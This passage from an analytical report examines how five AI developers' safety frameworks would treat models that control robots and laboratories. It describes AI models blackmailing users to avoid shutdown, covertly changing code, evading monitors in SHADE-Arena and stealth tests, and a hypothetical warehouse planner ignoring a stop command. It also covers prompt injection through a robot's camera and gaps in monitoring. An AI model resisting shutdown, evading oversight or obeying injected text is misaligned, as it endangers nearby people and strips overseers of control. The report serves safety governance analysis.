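Google is the developer most likely to have to decide whether its own VLA falls within its framework, and the answer depends on how it classifies the model. If a new Gemini Robotics VLA is a new frontier model, Google must assess it before the first external deployment, unless the low-risk exception applies. If it is a later version of Gemini, the two conditions about capabilities and risk apply. If it is neither, Google may check it but need not. There are reasonable arguments for each reading, since the robot models come from Gemini but have their own names, purposes and model cards. A developer could settle this with one sentence stating that a model trained to produce physical actions counts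 as new.

Suppose Google trained a small, separate vision-language-action (VLA) model, with three billion parameters, to run one type of warehouse arm. Leaving it outside the framework's scope makes sense for the threats the frameworks cover, because it could not explain how to culture a pathogen or write an exploit. Assessing every such model would also take staff away from models that could. The argument is weaker for physical harm, which depends heavily on the machine's strength, where it works and how many copies there are. A small model running a hundred thousand heavy machines could do more damage through one fault than a much more capable model running a single laboratory robot.

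If a different company trained the small VLA, none of the five frameworks would apply to it, because each covers only its own developer's models. Many of the best-known VLAs come from robotics companies such as Physical Intelligence and Figure. Physical Intelligence built its first general robot model, π0, on PaliGemma, a small open model from Google. Even a full assessment of PaliGemma by Google would have happened before anyone turned it into a robot controller.

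When a robotics company uses a frontier language model as a planner through an API, the model has probably already gone through the framework's full process as a chatbot or coding agent. From the developer's point of view, nothing about the model or its release has changed. xAI acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate all the ways the public might use a model.

An assessment could still cover the robot in other ways. OpenAI tests its models with the best supporting software available, and Google tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. In principle, either company could include the software that connects a planner to a robot. But both choose tests to suit their existing threat scenarios, so they would include a robot only if it helped with, for example, making a weapon. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including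 deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review would probably cover a deal to run a manufacturer's whole fleet of humanoids on Claude, but probably not a start-up with an ordinary account and one robot arm.

Developers can't reasonably be expected to run a new assessment for every customer, and a robot's maker knows far more than the model's developer about the robot's weight, speed and emergency stop. But the developer can test a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it may be able to see that hundreds of customers are using the same model to run machines. A sensible rule would probably require a new assessment when such use becomes common or when the developer starts selling its own robot interface. Only the interface clearly fits OpenAI's example of a significant new feature.

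Tesla, a sister company of xAI, already offers Grok as a voice assistant in its cars. If Tesla also put Grok in its Optimus robot, the robot would be an embodied deployment if Grok chose its next action, but not if Grok only handled conversation, because Grok would not then be controlling the machine.

Whether Optimus is in scope then depends on an ambiguity in xAI's trigger for use or integrations. If "into xAI's systems" applies to both use and integrations, the trigger would not cover Optimus, which is Tesla's system. If the phrase applies only to integrations, the trigger would cover any use of the model that materially increases risk, including use by Tesla. The wider reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the narrower one is perhaps more natural English. xAI can choose not to evaluate under either reading, so the difference matters less than it first appears.

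Other arrangements would give clearer answers. If xAI trained a special version of Grok for Optimus, releasing that updated model would itself trigger an evaluation, regardless of who makes the robot. If Tesla trained the robot's model without Grok, xAI's framework would not apply, and Tesla is not among the twelve companies whose policies METR surveyed. A serious accident with a Grok-controlled Optimus could also prompt an evaluation, though only after the harm had occurred, since xAI collects incident reports from companies that build on its models.

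Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a comparable arrangement. Its self-driving company, Waymo, built a research driving model called EMMA on Gemini in 2024. Google must assess a model before deploying it externally, but it is debatable whether giving a model to a sister company counts as external deployment. A developer affiliated with companies that make robots should state whether it counts giving them a model as external deployment.

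### How a robot model compares with the legal compute lines

Some laws determine scope by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows these laws and covers frontier models as California defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold, so a robot model could be in scope under one document and out of scope under the other.

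The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act set their lines at 10^26, ten times higher. Anyone with a few published figures can estimate where a VLA falls:

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

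Most AI training runs on chips called GPUs. Utilisation is the fraction of a GPU's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other.

OpenVLA, an open robot model that academic and industry researchers released in 2024, makes a good example because its makers published the numbers. They trained it on 64 Nvidia A100 chips for 14 days, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format normally used for this work. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the robot training took:

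21,500 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1 × 10^22 operations

The utilisation figure is a guess, but a different figure couldn't change the answer much. Even 100% utilisation, which is impossible, would give only 2.4 × 10^22.

The estimate also has to include the training of OpenVLA's base model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Meta trained it for 184,320 A100-hours, which comes to about 8.3 × 10^22 operations by the same formula. We can check this with a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. The two results are close, so 40% was a reasonable guess for that run at least.

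| Part of OpenVLA | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| Robot training | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Sum | 9.3 × 10^22 |
| EU line | 10^25 |
| California and New York line | 10^26 |

The sum is about one hundredth of the EU threshold and one thousandth of the state threshold. It leaves out the image-recognition models that OpenVLA also uses, but even doubling it would leave it far below both thresholds. The same 64 chips would have to run for about 40 years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations through robot training alone. Newer VLAs can be larger, so this estimate does not prove that every robot model is below the thresholds.

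The result is very different for a VLA built on a frontier model. If the base model took 10^26 operations to train, robot training on OpenVLA's scale would add only 0.01%. California counts the original training together with later fine-tuning by the developer, and the EU also uses a cumulative total. A developer's own VLA can therefore exceed the compute threshold almost entirely because of the base model's training. Both definitions also require a general model, and lawyers could argue about whether a VLA that outputs only gripper movements is still one.

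Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. OpenVLA's robot training took about 12% of the compute used to train its base model, and the share would be far smaller for a frontier model. A robot company could therefore turn a model above the EU line into a VLA without taking on the legal duties of a model provider. The original developer's duties would still apply to the model it released.

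## Testing the misuse thresholds against physical action

Once a model is in scope, its developer compares it with the framework's thresholds. Many of these concern misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause severe harm. The main misuse threats in the five frameworks are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, at Google and xAI, manipulation. This section examines whether each threat involves a machine that the model moves.

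Having a robot body does not affect whether a model meets Google's manipulation threshold. A model meets it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A humanoid robot that did this would meet the threshold because of its conversation, so a chatbot with the same skill would meet it too.

### OpenAI's "tools and equipment" clause

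A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological and chemical capabilities if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat. The second is that people can connect the model to "tools and equipment" and it then completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

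The second half implies coverage of physical action more clearly than any other text in the five frameworks. Making a biological agent involves physical work, such as dispensing liquids and incubating samples. If no person does this work, the model must be controlling machines that do. Most other weapons thresholds mention only "help" or "uplift", so they cover physical action only if running a machine for someone counts as help.

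The clause also applies to a model that "can be" connected to equipment, even if no one has connected it, so OpenAI can't avoid the threshold by leaving the connection to a customer. The clause still covers physical action only by implication, because the equipment is a means of making a weapon and OpenAI does not list the control of machines as a separate risk.

The clause also mentions only biological threats, although the category includes chemical ones. An automated laboratory that made a chemical weapon could count only under the first half, if the weapon was new, or under the lower High threshold, which covers meaningful help for people with basic technical training. The clause covers making an agent but not releasing it.

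"Without human intervention" is also a demanding condition. Read literally, it would exclude a laboratory where one technician refills the machines. A more sensible reading would ignore routine chores like this, since they require none of the skill that makes such weapons hard to produce. OpenAI doesn't say how much human work the condition allows.

### A laboratory run by GPT-5

An experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gives some idea of how close current systems are to this. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the two companies connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers order through software. GPT-5 had the harmless task of finding a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent protein, a standard test case, with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells.

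Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for plates with 384 small wells and wrote each design as a structured file. Software checked that the design followed the rules on layout, controls, volumes and available ingredients. Ginkgo's control program then turned the file into instructions for a set of carts. Each cart had one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator, and a robot arm to load it, and a track carried the plates between the carts. The laboratory measured how much protein each recipe produced and returned the data to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round.

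Smith and colleagues report that the system tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's announcement gives higher totals of more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Staff prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. Early on, GPT-5 flagged that repeat measurements of the same recipe varied by more than 40%, and Ginkgo reworked its stock solutions until the typical variation was 17%. Staff also improved the DNA and cell extract and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. From the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record. These contributions make it hard to tell how much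 of the improvement came from the model. The $422 figure comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes. The same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein in the robots' 384-well plates.

The experiment therefore fell well short of a full cycle without human intervention. Better automation could take over some of the work people did, such as loading, but fixing the stock solutions took experienced people. GPT-5 also chose from a list of ingredients that Ginkgo controlled, so the operator of a cloud laboratory can limit what a model makes even if the model's own safeguards fail.

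Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University had demonstrated a simpler version in 2023 with Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan and run ordinary chemical reactions on a liquid-handling robot while people moved the plates between instruments. OpenAI's clause leaves out chemistry, even though it was among the first subjects in which a language model ran laboratory equipment.

OpenAI related the Ginkgo work to its framework only in general terms, writing that the results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses and mitigates through the Preparedness Framework. It did not mention the equipment clause or say how close the system had come to meeting it.

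OpenAI's later tests don't answer that question either. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four current tests for the Critical biological level. In each, the model predicts the results of laboratory work that other people did, such as how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional mark on all four. On the human protein test, for example, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology and kept it at High.

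These tests measure skill at biological design, which matters most for the half of the threshold about new threats. The half about equipment also includes regulated agents that already exist, and a model wouldn't need to design anything new to make one. It would need to run a laboratory reliably, which none of the four tests measures. OpenAI's tests for the High level come closer to measuring this. In one, the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure that an expert has used in practice, but it only has to write down the answer. Astra scored 48%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored about 36%.

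OpenAI seems aware of the gap. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders that helped it define the main bottlenecks for an attacker, including laboratory automation. It also says it is expanding its tests to cover more routes to harm. A safe test of the equipment clause could reuse the Ginkgo set-up with another harmless protein and record each time a person had to step in.

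### How the other four companies word the biological threat

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Running an automated laboratory for a student would clearly be significant help, so the threshold covers such a laboratory by implication. It does not require that people be absent.

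Anthropic's second threshold, for novel weapons, looks closer to OpenAI's clause because it describes "end-to-end" work, from designing the agent to disseminating it. But a team of people does this work, using the model. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. The threshold depends on whether the model can replace that specialist. A model could meet it by giving advice as good as the specialist's to a team working by hand, but replacing all the team's technicians would not be enough without the specialist's knowledge. Physical action by the model could add to this danger but is not necessary for it.

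Google's threshold is more general. A model reaches it if, in Google's reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift over what they could do without generative AI to increase expected harm at a severe scale. Google's risk domain includes the "execution" of an attack as well as its preparation, so running equipment would fit the wording. Google would notice this ability only if one of its scenarios included an automated laboratory, and the threshold does not describe the scenarios. People with modest resources are unlikely to own such a laboratory, but they might be able to rent time in one.

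Meta's second version, from April 2026, describes its scenarios in more detail. In one, small groups with low or moderate skills become able to complete complex chemical or biological workflows. In others, skilled groups scale up production of a dangerous agent or develop a new one. The wording could apply to a model that ran a laboratory for such a group. But Meta's examples of the abilities a model would need are mostly kinds of knowledge, such as PhD-level proficiency in a specialty. The example closest to practical work is using biological design tools, which are software. An evaluation based on this list could miss a model that knew no more than its predecessor but could operate the equipment.

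However, Meta's framework is also the only one of the five current texts that mentions controlling robots. Meta may need to publish a new report on a released model's risks if a change materially increases the model's capabilities in one of Meta's risk domains, and the framework gives "robotics control" as an example of such a change. Meta treats robot control as something that could worsen its existing risks, so the framework still does not expressly cover it. But if a Meta model gained the ability to run laboratory robots, the company would have a clear reason to reconsider the biological threat.

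xAI's framework of June 2026 says that its models apply heightened safeguards when someone asks them to "act as an agent or tool" to enable the synthesis of chemical warfare agents. It treats biological, radiological and nuclear weapons similarly. An AI agent that sent instructions to laboratory equipment would fit this description well. xAI's safeguards respond to the user's request or evident intent, though, so they might not react to a long series of laboratory instructions that each looked ordinary.

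All five frameworks cover an automated weapons laboratory by implication, but only OpenAI's describes the equipment. The companies' safeguards were largely built to assess language. In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5's output was a file of ingredients and volumes, and a filter would need to identify what that mixture makes.

### Machines that a model hacks

Cyber thresholds apply to machinery because an attacker who takes over the computers that control it can make it do damage. Factories, power stations and water works run on industrial control systems, which are computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps and motors. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing how fast they spun.

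OpenAI lists hacking "military or industrial systems" as one way a model at its Critical cyber level could lead to catastrophe. Meta lists cyberattacks that cause large-scale casualties, although its examples are ransom and the theft of company secrets. xAI includes attacks on systems that matter for infrastructure or national security. Google's threshold covers help with "high impact cyber attacks" that would add to expected harm at a severe scale, whatever the target. All four would cover a model that could break into a manufacturer's control server and take over its robots, if the harm could be large enough. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so a hacked factory would count only if it fit one of the table's other threats.

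None of these thresholds covers a machine that the model has permission to control. Suppose a model runs a company's driverless forklifts, and its user orders it to drive them into a crowd. The user owns the forklifts and gave the model its login, so the model doesn't have to break into anything. If it had broken into another company's forklifts to cause the same injuries, the cyber threshold could apply. The thresholds measure a model's ability to get into computers it should not have access to, which is a separate skill from steering a forklift.

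An outsider could also take over a robot by manipulating the model that runs it, for example by showing the robot's camera a sign with written instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which malicious text in a model's input changes what it does. A threshold for the model's own hacking ability doesn't apply, because the model is the target of the attack. Some of the developers' safeguards could still help. xAI says it works to stop attackers from hijacking applications that run on Grok, which could include a robot. In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for the previous model. OpenAI doesn't describe any of those tests as involving a robot.

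### What the Astra designation required

Astra, which OpenAI designated as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, is the best available example of what happens when a model crosses one of these thresholds. The main evidence was that Astra could attack well-protected software without expert guidance. According to OpenAI, it found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Staff then realised that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

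The designation led to requirements during development and at release. OpenAI decided that it had to protect against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. During development, besides the stricter isolation it had introduced in August, it encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all of Astra's tool use. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. On 28 August, after the new rules were in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused.

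For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders.

OpenAI's analysis included physical systems only as targets. Its 1 September announcement of the designation mentions neither robots nor industrial machinery. The system card, published two days later, lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, a major break-in at international financial institutions, and the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.

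The tests OpenAI describes do not include an attack on a working industrial plant. The closest are a set of reverse-engineering problems, some involving firmware (the software built into devices), and a set of challenges from the security company Irregular that cover real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, and the successes OpenAI lists were against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

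OpenAI reached its conclusion without an industrial test, because breaking into hardened software was enough to meet the threshold. Many industrial controllers are also older and less well protected than a modern browser. But causing a disaster at a chemical plant takes some knowledge of the plant as well as access to its computers. For each scenario, OpenAI considers how much easier Astra makes it to find flaws, build an attack and keep access, but not whether Astra would have the necessary plant knowledge, such as which valve to open.

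The new safeguards also have weaknesses that matter more for robots than for ordinary software. The monitoring for unauthorised behaviour runs while the model works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitoring intervenes. People can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't undo a blow from a robot arm. Ending the model's conversation may not stop a robot safely, since it may need to put down a load or keep its balance.

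Coverage also depends on how customers connect to the model. OpenAI does not use this monitoring on its Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. A simple robot planner could still work there, because it only has to name the next action. On the newer Responses interface, the system checks requests that arrive without a lasting record of the conversation, but it can't link them or pause the work automatically. Requests from a robot that sent each camera image separately could be handled this way.

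### A robot ordered to hurt people

The hardest case for the misuse thresholds is one in which a user tells a robot to attack people and it does. The user owns the robot, so nobody has hacked anything, and the attack involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. One robot that injures one person would fall below every framework's level of severe harm, so the fairer test is a person who orders thousands of machines to attack at once.

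| Developer and version | Verdict on a large robot attack | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Not covered by a threshold | The weapons rows are limited to chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI, 2 | Discretionary | No Tracked Category fits, but OpenAI can add one that meets its five criteria |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | Discretionary | No risk domain fits, but Google looks for others and can add them at its yearly review |
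| Meta, 2 | Discretionary | Meta says it will include other risks that meet its four criteria |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Implied, but weakly | xAI aims to prevent the use of its models for "large-scale violence" |

xAI's phrase comes closest, but it appears under a heading about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the same sentence, xAI says it wants to prevent people from using its models to develop or spread weapons of mass destruction. Taken alone, "large-scale violence" would cover an attack by a fleet of humanoids. The rest of the section is about weapons of mass destruction, though, and so are the benchmarks that xAI describes there. xAI has stated an aim that fits the robot without describing a test that would show whether a model could carry out such an attack.

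xAI's most basic safeguard may be more useful. It trains its publicly deployed models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime. An order to hit someone shows that intent, even if there is only one victim. The safeguard would be less reliable if the user broke the attack into innocent-looking movements. It might also not apply to a special model that xAI supplied to a robot maker and never released to the public.

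OpenAI's Research Category "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" does not cover misuse of an obedient robot fleet. It includes illegal activities that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed" or on the model's own initiative. The first case describes a user giving orders, while the second belongs with loss of control. But the category also requires that the model can survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources. An obedient fleet needs none of these abilities, so OpenAI would have to extend this category or create a new one to cover this misuse.

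Neither of the monitoring systems OpenAI built for Astra would catch a robot carrying out a user's violent order. One looks for actions outside the user's intended instructions, but the robot would be doing what the user intended. The other looks for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. OpenAI does train Astra to refuse help with violence, and reports that it handles requests to help plan violent attacks more safely than its predecessor. But the company treats this as general model safety, separate from its work on the framework, so a failure to refuse would not count towards a capability threshold.

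Meta has the least discretion over whether to add new risks. It holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes and designs new tests if it finds any. It also says it "will" include other risks that its threat modelling identifies if they meet four criteria, which are much like OpenAI's five. If Meta concluded that a robot attack met these criteria, its framework would require it to add the risk. Google says only that it will update its approach "as appropriate", which leaves it more freedom to find a risk and do nothing.

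Anthropic's policy has no threshold for a robot attack. Its recommendation for the whole industry on catastrophic harm by users is broad enough to cover such an attack. That recommendation applies now that Anthropic has met the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic has not promised to follow it if other developers do not.

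## Testing the autonomy and loss-of-control thresholds against robots

A robot can also do damage that nobody ordered. The frameworks address this through thresholds for models that act on their own, which developers place under autonomy, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its makers and users did not intend) or loss of control. Most of these thresholds are worded broadly enough to cover models that control robots, but the tests are much less suited to them because developers run nearly all of the tests on software and office tasks.

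All five frameworks can be tested against the same hypothetical case. A logistics company uses a frontier model to plan the work of 300 driverless forklifts and mobile robotic arms, and has asked it to finish the day's orders by six. A supervisor sees a worker walk into a busy aisle and sends the fleet a stop command, but the machines keep moving.

### Disobedience and ordinary robot error

The warehouse's wireless network may have dropped the stop command. The model may have misread it and stopped the machines in the wrong aisle. Or the model may have understood the command and carried on because stopping would have left orders unfinished, which is the only one of these cases in which it is misaligned.

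Network logs would show whether the stop command arrived. Telling whether the model misread the command or disobeyed it takes an experiment, such as replaying the scene in simulation a few hundred times while varying how much work is left when the command comes. If the model disobeys to finish its task, it should fail to stop more often the more work is left. If it misreads commands, it should fail about as often with two orders left as with two thousand, and more often when the wording is unclear. The model's written reasoning may also help, though it can omit the real reason the model didn't stop.

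The autonomy thresholds cover disobedience and do not address ordinary error. Anthropic writes that a system might be directed towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". Here "inadvertently" describes how the system came to have the goal, so a forklift that drops a pallet after misjudging its weight would not meet the threshold. OpenAI traces loss of control to misalignment, deception and self-improvement. Its definition includes the inability to "reliably" shut down a model, which, read literally, might cover a faulty radio link, but its measures of the risk do not cover one.

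Errors probably cause far more robot injuries than disobedience does, but most of these injuries are too small for the frameworks to cover. But a single fault that reaches a very large fleet at once, perhaps through a software update, could do more harm than a disobedient model in one warehouse without coming near an autonomy threshold.

### Thresholds that depend on another danger

Anthropic's row on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings depends largely on where a model is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

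Nothing in this row excludes robots. A model that ran the maintenance machines at a nuclear weapons store would have physical access to sensitive assets. Anthropic doesn't define that term, but it expects the row to apply in the near term mostly to systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Later, the row may also apply in government and other high-stakes settings. A model that ran forklifts in a garden furniture warehouse would control heavy machinery, but it wouldn't have the kind of access that worries Anthropic.

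One of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry fits software better than robots. Anthropic suggests that developers could show that their models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, and adds that "irreversible" would generally mean unnoticed. This makes sense for code, because engineers who spot a malicious change can usually remove it. But if a robot wrecks a vaccine production line, the damage is hard to reverse even when people notice it immediately. A model could therefore be very bad at secret sabotage and still be able to do lasting damage with a robot. This gap is probably small, since Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe, and visible damage gives people a chance to respond.

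OpenAI's Research Categories also tie autonomy to other harms. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise one of the "High" threat models, such as a cyberattack. These threat models all belong to the three Tracked Categories, so a robot's physical abilities count only if they help realise one of them, as they might in a laboratory. Running a warehouse for a month without supervision would not count as Long-range Autonomy under this definition.

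Autonomous Replication and Adaptation includes resisting shutdown, which seems closer to the warehouse case, but the category also has other conditions, including the ability to replicate and severe total harm. A model can drive a forklift away to keep people from switching it off, but controlling the forklift doesn't help the model copy its weights to another server. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

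The Research Category Undermining Safeguards fits disobedience better. It covers a model's ability and propensity to act against the safeguards that people place on it, and a stop command is surely a safeguard in the ordinary sense. For a model with High or Critical capabilities in a Tracked Category, OpenAI's listed response is to require a safeguards case that holds up despite this behaviour. GPT-6 Astra meets that condition because of its cyber capabilities. Its safeguards case would therefore have to cover the risk that a disobedient Astra hacks something, but not the risk that it physically injures someone, for example by hitting them with a vehicle.

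### Definitions of losing control

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition includes the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, evasion of a user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be "a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. A chatbot can extort and steal, but a robot could also assault someone directly, so this definition of loss of control fits robots best.

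OpenAI measures the risk with tiers that don't mention physical bodies or assault. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI's examples are coding tasks, software with hidden flaws, and detailed plans that include acquiring resources. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

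Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness also applies whether or not a model has a robot body. A model reaches it when, without additional mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting, which could be a warehouse. Stealth means the ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms. This definition does not require secrecy, so openly overriding a supervisor's stop command would arguably count.

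xAI defines loss of control in nearly the same words as OpenAI but states no capability threshold for it. xAI calls the exact scenarios speculative, and argues that many of them assume dual-use abilities it already tracks, such as hacking skills that let a model spread across servers or prevent a shutdown. This is a good argument for a model on a server, which has to defeat a computer system to keep running against its operator's wishes. A robot has simpler options. It can move out of reach, block a door, or hold a load over somebody so that cutting the power becomes dangerous. xAI's cyber tests would not detect any of these abilities.

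Meta defines loss of control most strictly, as a situation in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could have a major effect on the real world, and have no feasible way of regaining that control. Meta sets thresholds for only two failures of control, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Losing the ability to shut a model down is part of the definition but has no separate threshold. Meta lists two further failures, loss of containment and loss of people's capacity to understand, review or override AI decisions, as emerging threats that need more research.

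### Meta's entry on physical autonomy

Besides mentioning robotics control as a possible change to a model, Meta's framework lists "physical autonomy" among its emerging threats. It describes AI that coordinates drone swarms or distributed robotic systems much faster, more accurately or more cheaply than human operators could. It also describes AI that causes harm while running water treatment plants, power grids or embodied robots, either through its own malicious behaviour or because an attacker has exploited it. The sample outcome is large-scale death, injury or property damage from the operation of physical systems.

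Of the five frameworks, Meta's comes closest to expressly covering physical autonomy, but Meta does not yet assess the risk. Meta considers existing evaluation methods too immature to include it in the framework, so no threshold or release decision depends on physical autonomy. Coverage is still discretionary, but Meta has done more preparatory work than the other companies.

Meta has sketched a first test, which it says it may define in future. A model would try to achieve simple or moderately complex goals in a simulated environment, either directly or by writing software. Meta's example is to "fly a drone to land on a specific piece of furniture" in a house, starting from down the street. If the model failed, Meta might conclude that it couldn't do such things in the real world. If it succeeded, Meta could test it in a controlled physical environment.

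The sketch is mostly about misuse. In the sample scenario, a person gives the initial order and the machines then kill or injure people without meaningful human oversight, much like the case of a user who sends a fleet of robots to attack. The suggested safeguard, monitoring for signs of weaponisation such as queries about coordinating physical systems, might catch a malicious user but wouldn't help a warehouse supervisor whose fleet won't stop.

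### Software tests for wording that fits robots

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) shows what a loss-of-control assessment involves in practice. The assessment covered the model's ability to speed up AI development, selective performance in evaluations, misaligned tendencies, and how reliably people could monitor the model. Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". The report has no section on physical autonomy, although Meta released the model to outside developers through an API that supports tool and function calls, which is all a robotics company needs to use it as a planner.

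Meta also ran several of the tests on other companies' models, which gives 2026 results for four of the five developers.

| Test in Meta's report | What the model does | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | Carries out AI research tasks | 77.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| SHADE-Arena | Completes a hidden harmful task beside its main one, unnoticed by a monitor | 6.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
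| Google DeepMind's stealth tests | Gets around oversight in simulated settings | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests | Works out facts about itself and its setting | 55.1 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Faces a temptation to act against its users | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |

Agentic Misalignment is the closest of these to a stop command. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall that in the earlier experiments of that name, some models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score for a model with certain capabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed that standard, and Muse Spark 1.1's predecessor, at 47.7%, would only just have met it. The four newer cases from Lynch and colleagues are simulations, none involving a physical machine, in which AI agents covertly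 change code, help users commit fraud, mislabel transcripts and coach whistleblowers.

Anthropic's evidence comes from similar settings. The company began writing sabotage reports because it found it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its earlier threshold for automated AI research. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and partly from an assessment of how the company's current models behave. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, examines abilities such as opaque reasoning and secret keeping, which matter most to a model trying to deceive the people around it.

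The August 2026 edition of the Risk Report formalised the misalignment threat model in more detail than the other two, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong commentary. The edition also discusses an incident in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment, also focuses on misalignment risks, covering AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

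OpenAI's monitor of Astra's tool use could be more useful in a warehouse than any of the tests in Meta's table, because a planner moves a forklift by making a tool call. If the stop command was in the same conversation, the monitor could in principle detect that the next call contradicted it.

How well the software tests predict a robot's behavior depends on what kind of model controls it. A planner that resists shutdown in a simulated office would probably do so in a warehouse too, since it is the same model reading the same sort of text. But a planner that does badly on stealth tests could still be dangerous in a robot, because it may openly ignore a supervisor, and a two-tonne machine is hard to stop even when people can see what it is doing. The tests are weaker evidence for a VLA, because robot training has changed its weights and it may not write any reasoning or messages that testers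 could check for deception. The experiments that put models in control of robots are not done under the frameworks.

### The warehouse fleet under the five frameworks

An injury to one worker is too little harm to count under any of the frameworks, so the table assumes that the same planner runs many warehouses, that it understood the stop command, and that the resulting harm is large enough to count.

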